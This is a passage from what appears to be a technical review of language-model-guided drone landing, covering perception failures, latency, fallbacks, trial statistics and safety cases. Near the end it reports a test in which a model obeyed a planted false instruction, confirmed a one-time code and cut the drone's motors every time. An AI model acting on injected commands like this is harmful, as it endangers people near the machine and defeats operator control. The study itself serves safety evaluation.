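Only the first component made a mistake. Recursive feasibility holds throughout, because the controller always has a valid plan for the yard as the caption described it. A car masked by LanguageMPC, or an obstacle left off the list in the Arlington thesis, would likewise be missing from the controller's calculations.

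Retrieval cannot correct a caption that leaves out an object, because it only finds more information about the objects the caption mentions. A more capable language model would not help either unless it could see the image.

### How a false alarm spreads

Now suppose the yard is empty except for a chair, a towel and a cold drink 2 metres from the pad. The description might include a person who isn't there. *NOBODY Was There* (2026) documents captions that infer people from objects. For example, one model given a picture of a tropical drink by the sea described a person enjoying it.

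If BLIP does the same, the search returns the passage on pedestrians, and the language model outputs "yes". The planner then looks for a position. If the segmentation software mistakes the towel for a person, it puts a 3-metre buffer around the chair, and the buffer covers the pad. The drone then has to wait, divert or abandon the delivery.

Keeping boxes in place during an occlusion makes such errors last longer. The 2026 system created an average of 45 tracked objects in each 106-second flight, and 23% of them lasted a single frame, which Cai and colleagues describe as background artifacts. If the planner kept each of these artifacts for the full 3 seconds, phantom obstacles could remain on the map for up to about 30 seconds of the flight.

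A vision-language model that sees the image can also reject a safe site. In Ortiz and colleagues' tests, GPT-5-nano approved a clear roof in only 20% of the final checks in one scene, and often rejected it because it considered the tiles uneven. InternVL 2.5 chose the correct roof every time when its picture included a 30% margin around the roof, but never when the margin was 40%.

A false alarm is usually less serious than a missed person, but a phantom obstacle can still make the drone swerve toward a real one, or suddenly remove the space it needs to stop.

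### Depth sensing that the language model cannot override

Sending depth data directly to the controller would give the child some protection, as well as helping with the overlooked washing line discussed earlier. Suppose the drone keeps at least 0.5 metres sideways from anything its depth camera detects and can brake at 2 metres per second squared. The child comes within that distance after 1.5 seconds, when the drone is 1.5 metres up. The drone brakes and stops at a height of 1.25 metres just as the child arrives underneath, which leaves 25 centimetres above the child's head, ignoring the drone's own size.

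With depth sensing, the drone narrowly missed the child instead of hitting them. A controller that also estimated the child's speed and planned one second ahead could start braking a second earlier, at a height of 2.5 metres. If the system had recognized a child and applied a 3-metre buffer, the drone would not have started descending. LLM-Land's tests also suggest that depth sensing alone is not enough, since plain MPC had depth data and succeeded in only 34% of open-field trials.

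Depth measurements cannot entirely replace recognition, because a pond and a burning pad may both look flat. They can also miss thin or transparent objects, such as a washing line or a glass door.

### Requiring sensors to agree

A second sensor helps only if the system combines the two sensibly. The system should treat a warning from either sensor as a sign of danger and declare the pad clear only when both agree that it is. If each sensor misses 10% of people and their errors are independent, both will miss the same person 1% of the time. But if half of each sensor's misses have a shared cause, such as a table that hides the child from both, the combined rate is about 5%. A second sensor also adds false alarms. If each sensor raises a false alarm in 5% of empty yards, and these errors are independent, the system will raise one in almost 10%.

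The 2026 system instead needs the camera to identify a person and the depth image to locate them, so if either fails, it cannot create a person-sized buffer. The geometric map may still contain the obstacle, but with the smaller clearance that the designers wanted to improve on. Ortiz and colleagues also give each sensor a separate job, so the success rates they report do not measure how often one sensor corrects another's error.

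Two programs that analyse the same image provide a weaker check. *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) found that Grounding DINO's misses depended on where an object lay in the scene, and that the blind areas differed between prompts and models. A second model may therefore catch some of the first one's misses. In a related test, Venkat and Anjali had a separate model on the ground re-score the detector's 16 best candidate images. The share of people found rose from 44.9 to 53.7%, but the second model could not recover anyone missing from those 16 images.

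### How wide the margin should be

Designers can allow for known errors by planning for more clearance than they need. If the drone must stay at least $r$ metres from a person, a simple rule is

$$
r_{\text{plan}}=r+e+v\tau,
$$

where $e$ is the largest expected position error, $v$ is the person's top speed and $\tau$ is the age of the position data. Take the 1-metre limit from LLM-Land's tests, a position error of 0.25 metres and a walking speed of 1.2 metres per second. If the position is as old as LLM-Land's fastest answer, 1.45 seconds, the result is

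$$
1+0.25+1.2\times1.45\approx 3.0\ \text{metres}.
$$

The 3-metre buffer that LLM-Land gives pedestrians would then be just enough, with no margin for a child who starts to run. If a depth camera updated positions every tenth of a second, the required buffer would shrink to about 1.4 metres. The language model can take longer to identify an object as long as a separate sensor tracks its position.

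### What conformal prediction can guarantee

Engineers often have to guess the error $e$. Conformal prediction calculates a margin from past errors. Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Perceive With Confidence*, did this for a four-legged robot that had to avoid chairs. Their method needs a set of $N$ sample rooms in which someone has recorded where every obstacle really is. For each room, it finds the smallest amount $U_i$ by which the detector's boxes would have to grow to cover every obstacle, whichever sampled position the robot looks from. It then sorts these amounts and, in its basic form, chooses

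$$
q=U_{(\lceil (N+1)(1-\varepsilon)\rceil)},
\qquad
P(U_{\text{new}}\le q)\ge 1-\varepsilon .
$$

The subscript in brackets is a rank, counting from the smallest. With 400 rooms and a tolerated risk $\varepsilon$ of 15%, $q$ is the 341st smallest value. This works because if a new room comes from the same population as the others, its error is equally likely to have any rank among them. The method requires no knowledge of how the detector works. Dixit and colleagues use a slightly stricter version, which holds with 99% confidence for the particular rooms sampled.

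The calculation gave a margin of 0.73 metres on every side. With this margin, the real robot stayed safe in 90% of 30 chair arrangements, against a target of 85%. A version that averaged errors over viewing positions instead of using the worst one gave a margin of only 0.02 metres, and the robot hit a chair in half of the trials.

The guarantee assumes that the sample rooms are representative, the obstacles stay still, and the planner is safe when its map is right. A delivery company's first winter may violate the first assumption, and a child running through a yard violates the second. Guaranteeing a risk of at most one in 1,000 also requires at least 999 annotated yards. If the detector produces no box for a child in more than one in 1,000 yards, enlarging the boxes by any practical amount will not help.

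Conformal prediction can also handle doubt about what an object is. *Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Using Conformalized Semantic Maps* (2025) gives each cell of a map a set of possible labels from a fixed list. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *CoSMO*, extend this to lists that grow during a journey. The robot keeps every label $\ell$ whose text embedding is close enough to the visual embedding $v_j$ of cell $j$, then applies the largest clearance that any of them requires:

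$$
C_j=\{\ell : s(v_j,\psi(\ell))\le Q\},\qquad d_j=\max_{\ell\in C_j} D_{\text{safe}}(\ell).
$$

Here $s$ measures dissimilarity, $\psi(\ell)$ is the embedding of the label $\ell$, and $D_{\text{safe}}$ is the clearance that label requires. If a shape might be a garden statue, which needs 0.5 metres, or a child, who needs 3 metres, the robot keeps 3 metres away. A slower, more accurate model later supplies the true labels, and the system raises the threshold $Q$ when its sets of possible labels have missed too many of them.

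In 2,195 simulated episodes, the robot entered an object's safety zone in 25.5% of runs with a purely geometric map, 13.1% with the single most likely label for each object, and 9.8% with CoSMO. Giving every object the largest clearance reduced this to 8.9%, but the robot then reached its goals in only 8.7% of runs, compared with 13.8% with CoSMO. On a real four-legged robot, the most likely label was right 58% of the time, while CoSMO's sets of possible labels contained the true one 90.7% of the time, just above the 90% target. But the robot still entered a safety zone in 5 of 30 trials.

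The 90% is a long-run average over the robot's surroundings, so errors can still cluster in one yard. The safety guarantee also assumes that the robot detects every obstacle and that the slower model labels each correctly. More worryingly for a drone, when no known label fits an object, CoSMO gives it no extra clearance and relies on the geometric map. A drone over a yard should instead keep the largest clearance until it has identified the object.

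### Finding the stage that fails

Overall success rates cannot show whether a system failed because it missed the child, misjudged the danger or misplaced the buffer. Researchers could find out by repeating the same landings and replacing one stage's output at a time with the correct one. Motion-capture cameras could supply the true positions in one set of flights, and people could supply the correct labels in another. Grange and Glantz similarly replaced their detector's boxes with true ones. They found that the model's use of its tools lowered the score by only 0.03, so most of the remaining error came from perception.

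The trial should also include MPC with depth sensing alone, and MPC with a fixed table of clearances for each object type. If the table did as well as the language model, engineers could remove the language model, which is slow and unpredictable. To give the language model a fair chance, the yards should contain hazards that are not in the table, and moving manikins that are sometimes hidden by furniture. For each method, researchers would record how many people it missed, how close the drone came to them, and how many empty yards it refused.

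They would also have to test in yards not used in development. Venkat and Anjali's detector found 32.7% of people when frames from the same recordings appeared in both the training and test data, but only 12.3% at the same false-alarm target when the recordings were kept separate. Testing in familiar yards could overstate performance in the same way.

Current systems do not describe a scene reliably enough for a language model to be the only source of information about where people are. The evidence better supports using a language model to add clearance around obstacles that other sensors have already located. Even then, a correct warning protects the child only if it arrives while the drone still has room to stop.

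## Can the language model's decisions arrive in time?

A language model's warning about a child may take effect several seconds after the image it is based on was captured, and both the child and the drone will have moved by then. Published response times often include only the language model's part of this delay, which makes a system look faster than it is.

### What to include in the delay

Latency runs from the sensor reading to the moment the decision takes effect. For the delivery drone, it is the sum

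$$
L=t_{\text{sense}}+t_{\text{scene}}+t_{\text{net}}+t_{\text{text}}+t_{\text{check}}+t_{\text{MPC}} .
$$

The terms are the times needed to capture an image, describe the scene, send data over a network and back, generate the answer, parse and check it, and solve the next MPC problem with the new setting.

*Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026) measures the delay from the newest camera frame to the moment the controller has the plan, on the robot's own computer under its normal workload. It treats the model's running time on an idle processor as a lower bound on this delay, which can rule a model out but can't show that it is fast enough. Timing measurements can easily omit parts of the delay. For example, the records in *PhyAI* (2026) cover the model and a simulated environment, but not image capture, data transfer, queueing or the handoff to the motors.

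A latency figure that covers only the model can leave out the largest delay. Azimi, Farahani and colleagues (2026), in *Cloud, Edge, or Split?*, ran a small vision-language model on a remote server, where it took 0.72 seconds per request. Uploading the image over a weak mobile connection, averaging 2.1 megabits per second, took another 3.2 seconds, so the model accounted for less than a fifth of the total.

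The last term can also grow, because a language model on board competes with the controller for processor time and memory, which can slow the fast loop even if the loop never waits for the model's answer. *EdgePace* (2026) describes tests on Jetsons, Nvidia's small computers for robots, in which a simulated robot had 40 milliseconds to turn each sensor reading into a command. Scheduling the language model around this work cut missed deadlines by 50 to 96%, but some remained.

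### Typical delays and guaranteed ones

*How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (Bajrami, Elshamouty and Kraus, 2026) tested four language models as coordinators of a humanoid robot's skills. Half of the answers arrived within the median time, and 95% arrived within the 95th-percentile time.

| Model | Median (seconds) | 95th percentile (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, remote | 4.4 | 13.0 |
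| Claude Haiku 4.5, remote | 4.9 | 9.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, remote | 5.9 | 8.5 |
| Qwen3 8B, on a local graphics card | 1.26 | 1.66 |

GPT-4o-mini had the lowest median response time of the three remote models but the highest 95th percentile, so an engineer who chose by median would pick the model most likely to be very late.

Even a very high percentile of response times is not a guaranteed maximum. *Agentic Driving Coach* (2026) sets each model's deadline at its slowest answer in 300 test runs. On a powerful workstation, that was 186 milliseconds for the smallest model and 613 for the largest. If later calls resemble the test calls, the next one has a one in 301 chance of being slower than all 300, so about three calls in every thousand would miss the deadline. *Physical AI* warns against treating the slowest result in a benchmark as an upper bound.

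A safety argument needs a guaranteed maximum response time, but the language model doesn't have to provide it. A timer like the one suggested earlier for AESOP can start a fallback without waiting for the model's answer, and engineers can bound how long the timer and the fallback take to act. If the fallback is safe, a late answer makes the drone abandon a delivery without endangering people, so engineers can use the 95th percentile of the model's response time to predict how many deliveries it will abandon.

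### From seconds to metres

LLM-Land reports a fastest average latency of 1.45 seconds, during which a drone flying at 2.5 metres per second covers 3.6 metres. AESOP reports an average of 3.1 seconds for GPT-3.5 with written reasoning, during which the same drone would cover 7.8 metres. People also move during the delay. A person walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 2 metres in 1.45 seconds, twice the width of a 1-metre buffer. If the planner centres the buffer on the person's position in the original image, the person may have left it before it takes effect.

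*Stress-Query and Temporal Reliability of Vision-Language Models as copilots* (Sodre, Barcelona and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simple time limit equal to the drone's largest recoverable position error divided by its speed. In the paper's simulated corridor, this was 2.5 metres divided by 0.5 metres per second, or 5 seconds. At 2.5 metres per second, the limit in the same corridor would be only 1 second. The rule doesn't account for braking or people's movement.

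To include both, suppose a person walks straight toward the drone at speed $w$. The drone flies toward them at speed $v$, continues until the answer takes effect after $L$ seconds, and then brakes at rate $a$. To stop at least $r$ metres away, it must have captured the person on camera at a distance of at least

$$
D=(v+w)L+\frac{v^2}{2a}+\frac{wv}{a}+r .
$$

The first term is how much the gap shrinks during the delay, and the next two are how far the drone and the person travel while the drone brakes. The distances below assume braking of 2 metres per second squared, a walking speed of 1.4 metres per second and a 1-metre buffer.

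| Latency (seconds) | Distance needed at 2.5 m/s (metres) | Distance needed at 1 m/s (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 7.4 | 3.9 |
| 1.45 | 10.0 | 5.4 |
| 3.1 | 16.4 | 9.4 |
| 13.0 | 55.0 | 33.2 |

A drone that depends on a 3-second answer needs 16 metres to approach at 2.5 metres per second, and few suburban yards are that long. Slowing down helps a good deal and takes only more time and battery. But a 13-second answer comes too late at any speed if someone is already in the yard, because they could walk 18 metres while the drone hovered.

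Simulated flights by Sodre and colleagues show the effect of delay with little else changed. On a desktop computer, an 11-billion-parameter model answered in 3.3 seconds on average, and every mission succeeded. On a laptop, the same model took 31 seconds, and 31% of missions succeeded. Their smallest model answered in 2.4 seconds on the laptop and completed 80% of missions, but only 16.5% of its answers had the required format. The software discarded the rest, so the conventional program that flew the drone was probably the main reason for those successes.

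### Fast replanning with an old decision

An MPC loop that runs 20 times a second computes 62 plans in 3.1 seconds. Each plan uses a new measurement of the drone's position, but all of them rely on the same judgment that the pad was clear. Replanning this often corrects for wind, but it cannot account for a child who was not in the last image. *Beyond LLM Serving* (2026) describes the same tradeoff in robots that keep moving while a model computes. The motion hides the delay, but the observation used to choose the next action becomes increasingly out of date.

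A decision also gets older after it arrives. If the system sends a new image only when the last answer comes back, a decision is $L$ seconds old when it takes effect and almost $2L$ seconds old when the next one replaces it. With a latency $L$ of 3.1 seconds, the drone may be acting on a scene from 6 seconds ago. Sending an image every second, without waiting for the last answer, limits the age to about $L+1$ seconds.

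Peng and colleagues' pavement robot reached a remote model over a 4G connection with a median delay of 2.7 seconds. When the robot carried out the model's last choice and sent each new query only after receiving the previous answer, a human had to take over 8.15 times per 100 metres, compared with 3.49 times with the fast planner alone. Carrying out stale advice directly was therefore worse than having no advice, but takeovers fell to 0.87 per 100 metres when the same kind of advice only influenced the choice among newly planned paths.

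### Shorter answers

A shorter answer usually arrives sooner. Chen, Ling and colleagues (2023), in *TypeFly*, built an early drone system around this fact. They found that the delay of GPT-4, which ran remotely, roughly followed

$$
\text{latency}=aN_p+bN_o+c,
$$

where $N_p$ and $N_o$ are the numbers of input and output tokens (the fragments of text that the model processes) and $c$ covers the network and queueing. An output token took about 2,800 times as long as an input token. They therefore gave GPT-4 long instructions and had it answer in MiniSpec, a tiny programming language with two-letter commands. A routine that turns the drone in steps to look for an object takes 18 tokens in MiniSpec and 41 in Python.

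MiniSpec reduced the length of plans by 34% on average and the response time by up to 32%. Starting each command as soon as it was complete, while GPT-4 was still writing the next, brought the reduction in response time to as much as 62%. Average response times for eleven indoor tasks ranged from 1.1 to 1.6 seconds. Chen and colleagues measured only the time to the drone's first movement, which came before any program could check the whole plan. If the drone were flying over a yard, a designer would have to give up part of that reduction to check the plan first.

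Short answers still help, but many newer models reason at length before they write a visible answer. In the path-selection tests by Peng and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash wrote an average of 62 visible tokens but used about 3,150 more, presumably for hidden reasoning, and took 8.1 seconds. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used almost no hidden tokens, took 1.7 seconds and chose paths nearly as well.

Processing the input also adds more delay on a small computer, especially when the input includes an image. *LiteVLA-H* (2026) reports that a vision-language model on a Jetson AGX Orin took 51 milliseconds to produce a single action token, including 48 milliseconds to process the image and prompt. Answers of one to three sentences took 150 to 165 milliseconds.

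Some models return a probability for each listed option instead of writing text. *Decision models for UAVBench and the viability of edge deployment* (Michelson, Muric and colleagues, 2026) compared them with ordinary language models on 2,000 multiple-choice questions about drone missions. On a Mac, one such model answered 73% correctly, taking a quarter of a second per question, while the best of the small text-writing models scored 70% and took three times as long. But only one of the four option-scoring models could answer questions on the small Qualcomm board that stood in for a drone's computer.

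### On board or over a network

Azimi and colleagues ran the same 256-million-parameter model on a Jetson, on a remote server, and split between the two.

| Average bandwidth (megabits per second) | On board (seconds) | Remote (seconds) | Split (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 2.77 | 3.87 | 3.59 |
| 43.5 | 2.73 | 0.83 | 2.19 |
| 65 | 2.73 | 0.77 | 2.17 |

The size of the images implies that the remote server becomes faster at connection speeds above about 3.3 megabits per second. But these speeds are averages, and the slowest connection fell to zero at times, so no image could get through. The comparison also makes the server look faster than it would usually be, because the usual reason to go remote is to use a larger model, which takes longer to answer.

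Cai and colleagues chose an onboard model because their field radio sends only about 100 kilobits per second. They estimate that uploading one small image would take 8 seconds, and that a remote model would then take 1.6 to 2.8 seconds on average to answer. The upload estimate assumes more than five bits per pixel, so stronger compression would shorten the total delay, but probably not to the 0.8 seconds their onboard model takes.

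Measurements from November 2026 suggest that small models running on a drone can give short answers quickly, but not long ones. *A Hierarchical Onboard Vision-Language-Navigation Framework for Aerial Robots in Complex Environments* (2026) reports that an optimized 4-billion-parameter model takes 0.062 seconds per token on a Jetson Orin NX. At that speed, once the model has processed its input, a 20-token answer takes 1.2 seconds and 256 tokens of reasoning take 16 seconds.

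Other boards are much slower. The two text-writing models that Michelson and colleagues moved to the Qualcomm board took about 4.0 and 6.3 seconds per question, roughly 12 times as long as on the Mac. For 224 of the 1,999 questions run on both machines, the better model also gave a different answer on the board than on the Mac, although the model file and prompts were identical. Engineers therefore have to test both the model's speed and its answers on the computer that will be used in flight.

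For the delivery drone, a large remote model suits decisions that stay valid for minutes and come before the descent, such as which of two lawns to prefer. During the descent, the drone should not depend on the network.

### Calling the model only when something changes

A system can also avoid most of the delay by querying the language model less often. Cai and colleagues do this by storing one answer for each type of object. TypeFly lets designers request a new plan after a large movement, such as a turn of more than 180 degrees or 10 metres of forward flight. That rule responds to the drone's own motion, so it wouldn't react to a child who walks up while the drone hovers.

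*PEACE* (Uysal, Kehrer and Panichella, 2026) takes the idea furthest. A language model receives the user's request, the drone's state and a list of detected objects, and writes the whole mission in one call as a sequence of commands from a fixed set of tools. A conventional program then carries out the commands in order. It calls the model again only if a tool fails, and limits the number of new plans. A separate check clamps altitudes to a permitted band and blocks any command that would cross a geofence.

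Uysal and colleagues argue that calling a model after every step adds delay and creates more opportunities for false or badly formed commands. A single plan in a fixed format is also easier to inspect and log. They tested 108 written requests in simulation and found the plans most reliable when the request included specific numbers, such as "take off to 5 meters". The results are preliminary and include no success rates or response times, so the argument for PEACE depends on its design.

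Suppose the plan is to fly to the yard and land, and a child walks onto the pad during the flight. The drone is inside the geofence and the landing tool works, so every command can still succeed. Because nothing fails, the program never calls the model. Uysal and colleagues acknowledge that PEACE handles an obstacle that appears mid-mission only if the obstacle makes a tool fail.

A designer could make the landing tool fail unless a recent check shows a clear pad, or add an alarm like AESOP's. Either would trigger a new call to the model, but by then the drone would already be descending and the child would already be there. PEACE reduces how often a drone waits for an answer, but not how long it waits in an emergency, so it still needs a fallback that works without the model.

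### Deadlines set by the robot's clock

Iqbal (2026), in *Staleness Deadlines for Motion Plans during Onboard Reasoning*, has the robot calculate how long it can afford to wait. A simulated wheeled robot follows its current route down a corridor while a language model interprets a sign or a delivery request. The robot considers braking at various moments $s$ up to 10 seconds ahead and picks the latest safe one. Slightly simplified, the deadline is

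$$
T_{\text{safe}}=\max\{\,s:\ h_s(\tau)\ge\Delta_s(\tau)\ \text{at every checked time }\tau\text{ until the robot stops}\,\}.
$$

Here $h_s(\tau)$ is the predicted clearance from walls and people if the robot brakes at $s$, and $\Delta_s(\tau)$ allows for the robot straying from its predicted path. Each person's predicted position is a disc that grows with time. The robot brakes at $T_{\text{safe}}$ even if the language model has not yet returned an answer. If an answer comes earlier, the robot changes route only if the new route passes the same check before a scheduled switching time.

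The model, Qwen3-4B, sent the robot into a closed corridor in about 25% of missions without reasoning and about 1% with full reasoning. Fast answers can therefore be much worse, although they were not in Peng and colleagues' path-selection test. Full reasoning made too many missions late when a Jetson AGX Orin was also processing camera images. Limiting reasoning to 256 tokens met all of Iqbal's targets for signs, but answers still took an average of 45 seconds in live tests. The robot had two minutes for each of those missions, far longer than a drone has once a child appears below it.

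In 81,000 simulated missions, the robot never hit anyone while moving. But simulated pedestrians, who never gave way, walked into the stopped robot in 23% of the main tests and 32% of the live ones. Real people would usually walk around it, but a drone hovering at head height could still injure someone with its propellers, so its fallback should include climbing or moving away.

### When an answer is late, missing or malformed

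Existing systems handle late or invalid answers differently. *LLM-Foraging* (2026) gives a robot's query 30 seconds and returns to a standard rule if the answer is late, unreadable or not on the list of permitted actions. Peng and colleagues' system stops using advice that is more than 5 seconds old. If their model returns a path number that isn't on the image, the software first tries to read it as a row number in a table, which could select a path the model didn't choose. If the model's answer about an object has the wrong format, Cai and colleagues' system puts a cautious default box around that object.

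Returning to the standard rule is reasonable for a robot that gathers objects, but it can be dangerous for a drone that has queried the language model about smoke over its landing pad, because the standard plan is to land there. The delivery drone should record the time of each image, set a deadline before it sends the query, and respond as follows.

| Problem | Response |
|---|---|
| No answer by the deadline, for any reason | Start a fallback chosen in advance |
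| Answer arrives after the deadline | Don't resume the landing; use any warning to add caution |
| Wrong format, or an option not on the list | Reject the whole answer; ask again only if time remains |
| Valid answer, but people or objects have moved | Check it against current positions and reject it if it fails |

Permission should also expire sooner than a warning, since "the pad is clear" may be false two seconds later. *Approved Too Late* (2026) describes a rule that uses the remaining safety margin and how quickly conditions have been changing to estimate how long each permission stays valid. Once the permission is older than that, the system uses its fallback. Its age should be measured from when the image was taken, because measuring from when the answer arrived would make a slow answer seem more current than it is.

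### Measuring whether there is enough time

Whether a task leaves enough time depends on how the time available compares with the full latency, both measured in the same scene. The time available runs from when a hazard becomes visible to the last moment the drone can still avoid it. The full latency runs from the camera's exposure to the first changed motor command. Separate averages could mislead, because a crowded yard may both shorten the time available and lengthen the model's answer.

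Engineers should measure latency on the flight computer while it is warm and running its usual perception and control software. If the model is remote, they should also test over weak connections. They should report the slowest response times as well as the median, and how often the fast loop missed its deadlines. In a second set of trials, they should deliberately delay, drop and corrupt answers to test the timer and the fallback. To see how quickly decisions go out of date, they could ask the model again with the image from the moment its answer arrived and count how often the answer changes.

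Much of this can start in simulation. In Iqbal's live tests, the Orin ran the model and controlled a simulated robot in real time. Offline replays matched the live outcomes in 24 of the 32 missions where either recorded a close call, a wrong decision or a late arrival. The replays predicted less accurately when people would walk into the stopped robot, partly because the Orin ran out of time to check new routes more often than they predicted.

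The trials should also include a drone that starts its fallback as soon as the alarm sounds, a comparison missing from AESOP's tests. If waiting for the language model's answer saves few deliveries, or the answer often comes after the last safe moment even at low speed, the designer should move the decision to an earlier part of the flight or give it to a faster program.

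## What evidence should be required before deployment?

Researchers have tested most of these systems in a few dozen to a few hundred trials and reported how often they succeeded. These success rates can show that one design works better than another. But they are little help in estimating how often a drone will hurt someone, which is what a family with a landing pad in the yard needs to know.

### How the usual measures disagree

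Seven measures cover most of the published results. Task success is the share of trials that reach the goal. A collision is any contact, and a near miss occurs when the machine comes within a stated safety distance without contact. A constraint violation occurs when the machine breaks one of the controller's limits, and a solver failure occurs when the controller finds no plan. Correct decisions are language-model choices that match a reference answer. Needless fallbacks are flights the system abandons when nothing is wrong.

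A system can do well on several of these measures and still be dangerous. For example, suppose three drones each attempt 1,000 deliveries, and each finds a person at the pad on ten of them. The first drone always lands, the second always turns back, and the third turns back from nine of the ten occupied pads and 50 of the 990 clear ones.

| Measure | Always lands | Always turns back | Usually careful |
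|---|---|---|---|
| Safe deliveries | 99.0% | 0% | 94.0% |
| Correct decisions | 99.0% | 1.0% | 94.9% |
| Landings in occupied yards | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Needless fallbacks | 0 of 990 | 990 of 990 | 50 of 990 |
| Violations on the controller's own map | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The drone that lands on people scores better on each of the first two rows. Hazards are rare, so ignoring them lowers an overall score only slightly. Researchers should report missed hazards as a share of the hazardous scenes and false alarms as a share of the clear ones.

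The last row is all zeros because, in this example, the drones land in occupied yards only when the person is missing from the map. The true distances have to come from an outside measurement, such as motion capture.

Solver failure rates need a stated unit, such as failures per attempt or per descent. A controller that finds a plan on 99.9% of attempts, at 20 attempts a second, solves about 1,200 problems in a one-minute descent. If the failures are independent, about 70% of descents will contain at least one. A designer can also reduce the failure count to zero by making every constraint soft, but this turns solver failures into constraint violations.

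Near misses are more common than collisions, so they can give an earlier warning. A drone that swerves late around adults will probably have many near misses before it hits someone. But if its detector can't detect a child under a table, the first sign of trouble may be a collision.

### From the first safety benchmark to scored flights

*Defining and Evaluating Physical Safety for Large Language Models* (Tang, Chen and Ho, 2024), an early benchmark, scored usefulness and safety separately. It gave seven language models more than 400 drone instructions, which included ordinary tasks, requests for an attack, violations of flight rules, and unintentionally dangerous tasks. Two other language models judged the responses, and a simulator ran the code the tested models wrote to check for collisions.

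GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 93.75% for basic flying and 13.66% for avoiding collisions. CodeLlama, a small model for writing code, scored 99.12% for avoiding collisions but did poorly at basic flying. Part of CodeLlama's safety score may reflect its inability to fly, since a program that never takes off can't cause a collision.

Adding safety examples to the prompt raised GPT-3.5's collision score to 95.05% without any change to the model. A safety result therefore applies to the combination of a model and its prompt, and a designer who edits the prompt needs new results. The examples helped much less with accidental dangers, such as an instruction to take off, fly above a car and land.

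These models are now several generations old, and the benchmark mostly tested how they handled bad instructions. More often, the delivery drone gets a reasonable instruction, but the yard has changed.

*Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control*, the 2026 study of a server that checks a language model's commands, scored whole flights using flight data, the server's log and recorded radio messages, none of which the model could edit. Even so, the results depended heavily on one scoring rule. The first mission was to climb to 20 metres, hold for about ten seconds and land. Eight of eleven models passed at least 90% of the routine missions on ArduPilot, one of the study's two autopilots, when the hold time didn't count, but only one did when it counted.

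*Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* reports 110 attempts at the mission, which called for a ten-second hover. The drone hovered for within two seconds of that time in only 26 attempts, and it stopped before eight seconds in 53. If the drone is above a landing pad in a yard, those ten seconds might be the time a family has to move off the pad.

Another mission contained a false instruction to cut the motors. The server responded by requiring the model to confirm with a one-time code, and one model, Grok 4.20 with its reasoning turned off, returned the code and cut the motors in all ten trials. The simulated drone was on the ground and disarmed each time. Testing only routine missions would not have exposed this weakness.

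### What a number of trials can prove

LLM-Land's best result was 48 successes in 50 trials (96%). The 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 86% to 99%, so the system might fail anywhere from one landing in a hundred to one in seven.

For rare failures, the calculation is simpler. If each trial fails with probability $p$ and the trials are independent, the chance of $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. Engineers can rule out a failure rate of $p$ or more with 95% confidence once that chance falls to 5%, which requires

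$$
n\ \ge\ \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\ \approx\ \frac{3}{p}.
$$

| Result | Highest failure rate still plausible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| No failures in 500 trials | About 0.6%, or 1 in 167 |
| No failures in 30,000 trials | About 1 in 10,000 |
| One failure in 30,000 trials | About 1 in 6,300 |

A company that makes 1,000 deliveries a day with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 will average one failure every ten days. That may be tolerable if a failure means a parcel dropped in a flower bed, but not if it means an injured child.

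Thirty thousand flights are not out of reach. At two minutes each, ten drones flying eight hours a day would finish in about two weeks. The harder requirement is independence, because repeated flights in one yard mostly test that yard. If researchers fly $m$ times in each yard and outcomes in the same yard have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ flights are worth roughly

$$
n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}
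$$

independent ones. With 50 flights in each of ten yards and a correlation of 0.2, 500 flights are worth about 46. Five hundred successes would then put the failure rate below about 6.5%, not 0.6%.

Repeating only the failed trials also inflates the success rate. A system that succeeds 80% of the time will appear to succeed 96% of the time if every failure gets one more attempt. The drone server study fixed a defect and re-flew 49 failed trials on PX4, the second autopilot. Twenty-two passed, 20 failed again and seven had no valid repeat. The study calls the resulting success rates upper estimates. When it repeated 17 trials that had passed, three failed. A company seeking approval should set its scoring rules and its policy on repeats before the first flight.

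### Hazards too rare to turn up

Suppose a child walks under the descending drone in one delivery out of 2,000, and the drone hits the child every time. In 500 randomly chosen deliveries, there is a 78% chance that no child appears and the drone gets a perfect score.

Engineers can stage the hazard instead of waiting for it. The total risk per delivery is then

$$
P(\text{harm})=\sum_i P(H_i)\,P(\text{harm}\mid H_i)+P(\text{harm from unlisted hazards}),
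$$

where the $H_i$ are the listed hazards, defined so that they don't overlap. If the drone avoids a moving manikin in 300 independent staged trials, its failure rate for that hazard is below about 1%. Multiplying by 1 in 2,000 gives a risk below 1 in 200,000 deliveries. Showing the same with ordinary flights would take 600,000 of them. The saving depends on knowing how often children really walk under drones, which someone has to measure, and on manikins that move like children.

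Staging does not help with the last term. Engineers can estimate how often unlisted hazards appear by reviewing ordinary flights, but 3,000 flights without one would only put the rate below about 1 in 1,000, a far weaker bound than the one for the staged hazard. The language model was added to handle unlisted hazards, so the evidence is weakest for the cases where it should be most useful.

### Simulators and software updates

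A simulator can run 30,000 landings overnight, but the count reduces only the statistical error. If each real flight has a simulated counterpart, the real failure rate satisfies

$$
P(\text{real failure})\ \le\ P(\text{simulated failure})+P(\text{real failure, simulated success}).
$$

If 30,000 simulated flights all succeed, the failure rate in simulation is below 1 in 10,000. Engineers also have to fly real drones through the same scenes to estimate how often a real flight fails where the simulated one succeeds. If 300 real flights all succeed, that rate is below about 1%, but those flights would have shown that the overall failure rate is below about 1% even without the simulator. Simulation is therefore much more useful for finding failures than for proving that they are rare. To use it as stronger evidence of safety, engineers have to show that the simulator reproduces the causes of failure,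 such as sun in the lens and the rotor airflow that made AESOP's drone hop.

Trial results can also become invalid when the system changes. EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, notes that AI systems may be sensitive to changes in their operating context, data or model. If the safety claim rests on the language model's answers, a new version can force the company to repeat the whole trial, and a remote provider may change the model without warning. If the claim rests on a separate monitor and backup, the company can keep most of that evidence and repeat only the tests of how they work with the new model. This is a strong practical reason to prefer independent checks, whatever one thinks of the language model's judgment.

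### A safety case for the landing drone

A safety case starts with one claim and breaks it into smaller ones that engineers can support. For the delivery drone, the starting claim might be that, in stated conditions, the drone seriously injures someone in fewer than one delivery in a million. That figure is only an illustration, and choosing the real one is not an engineering decision.

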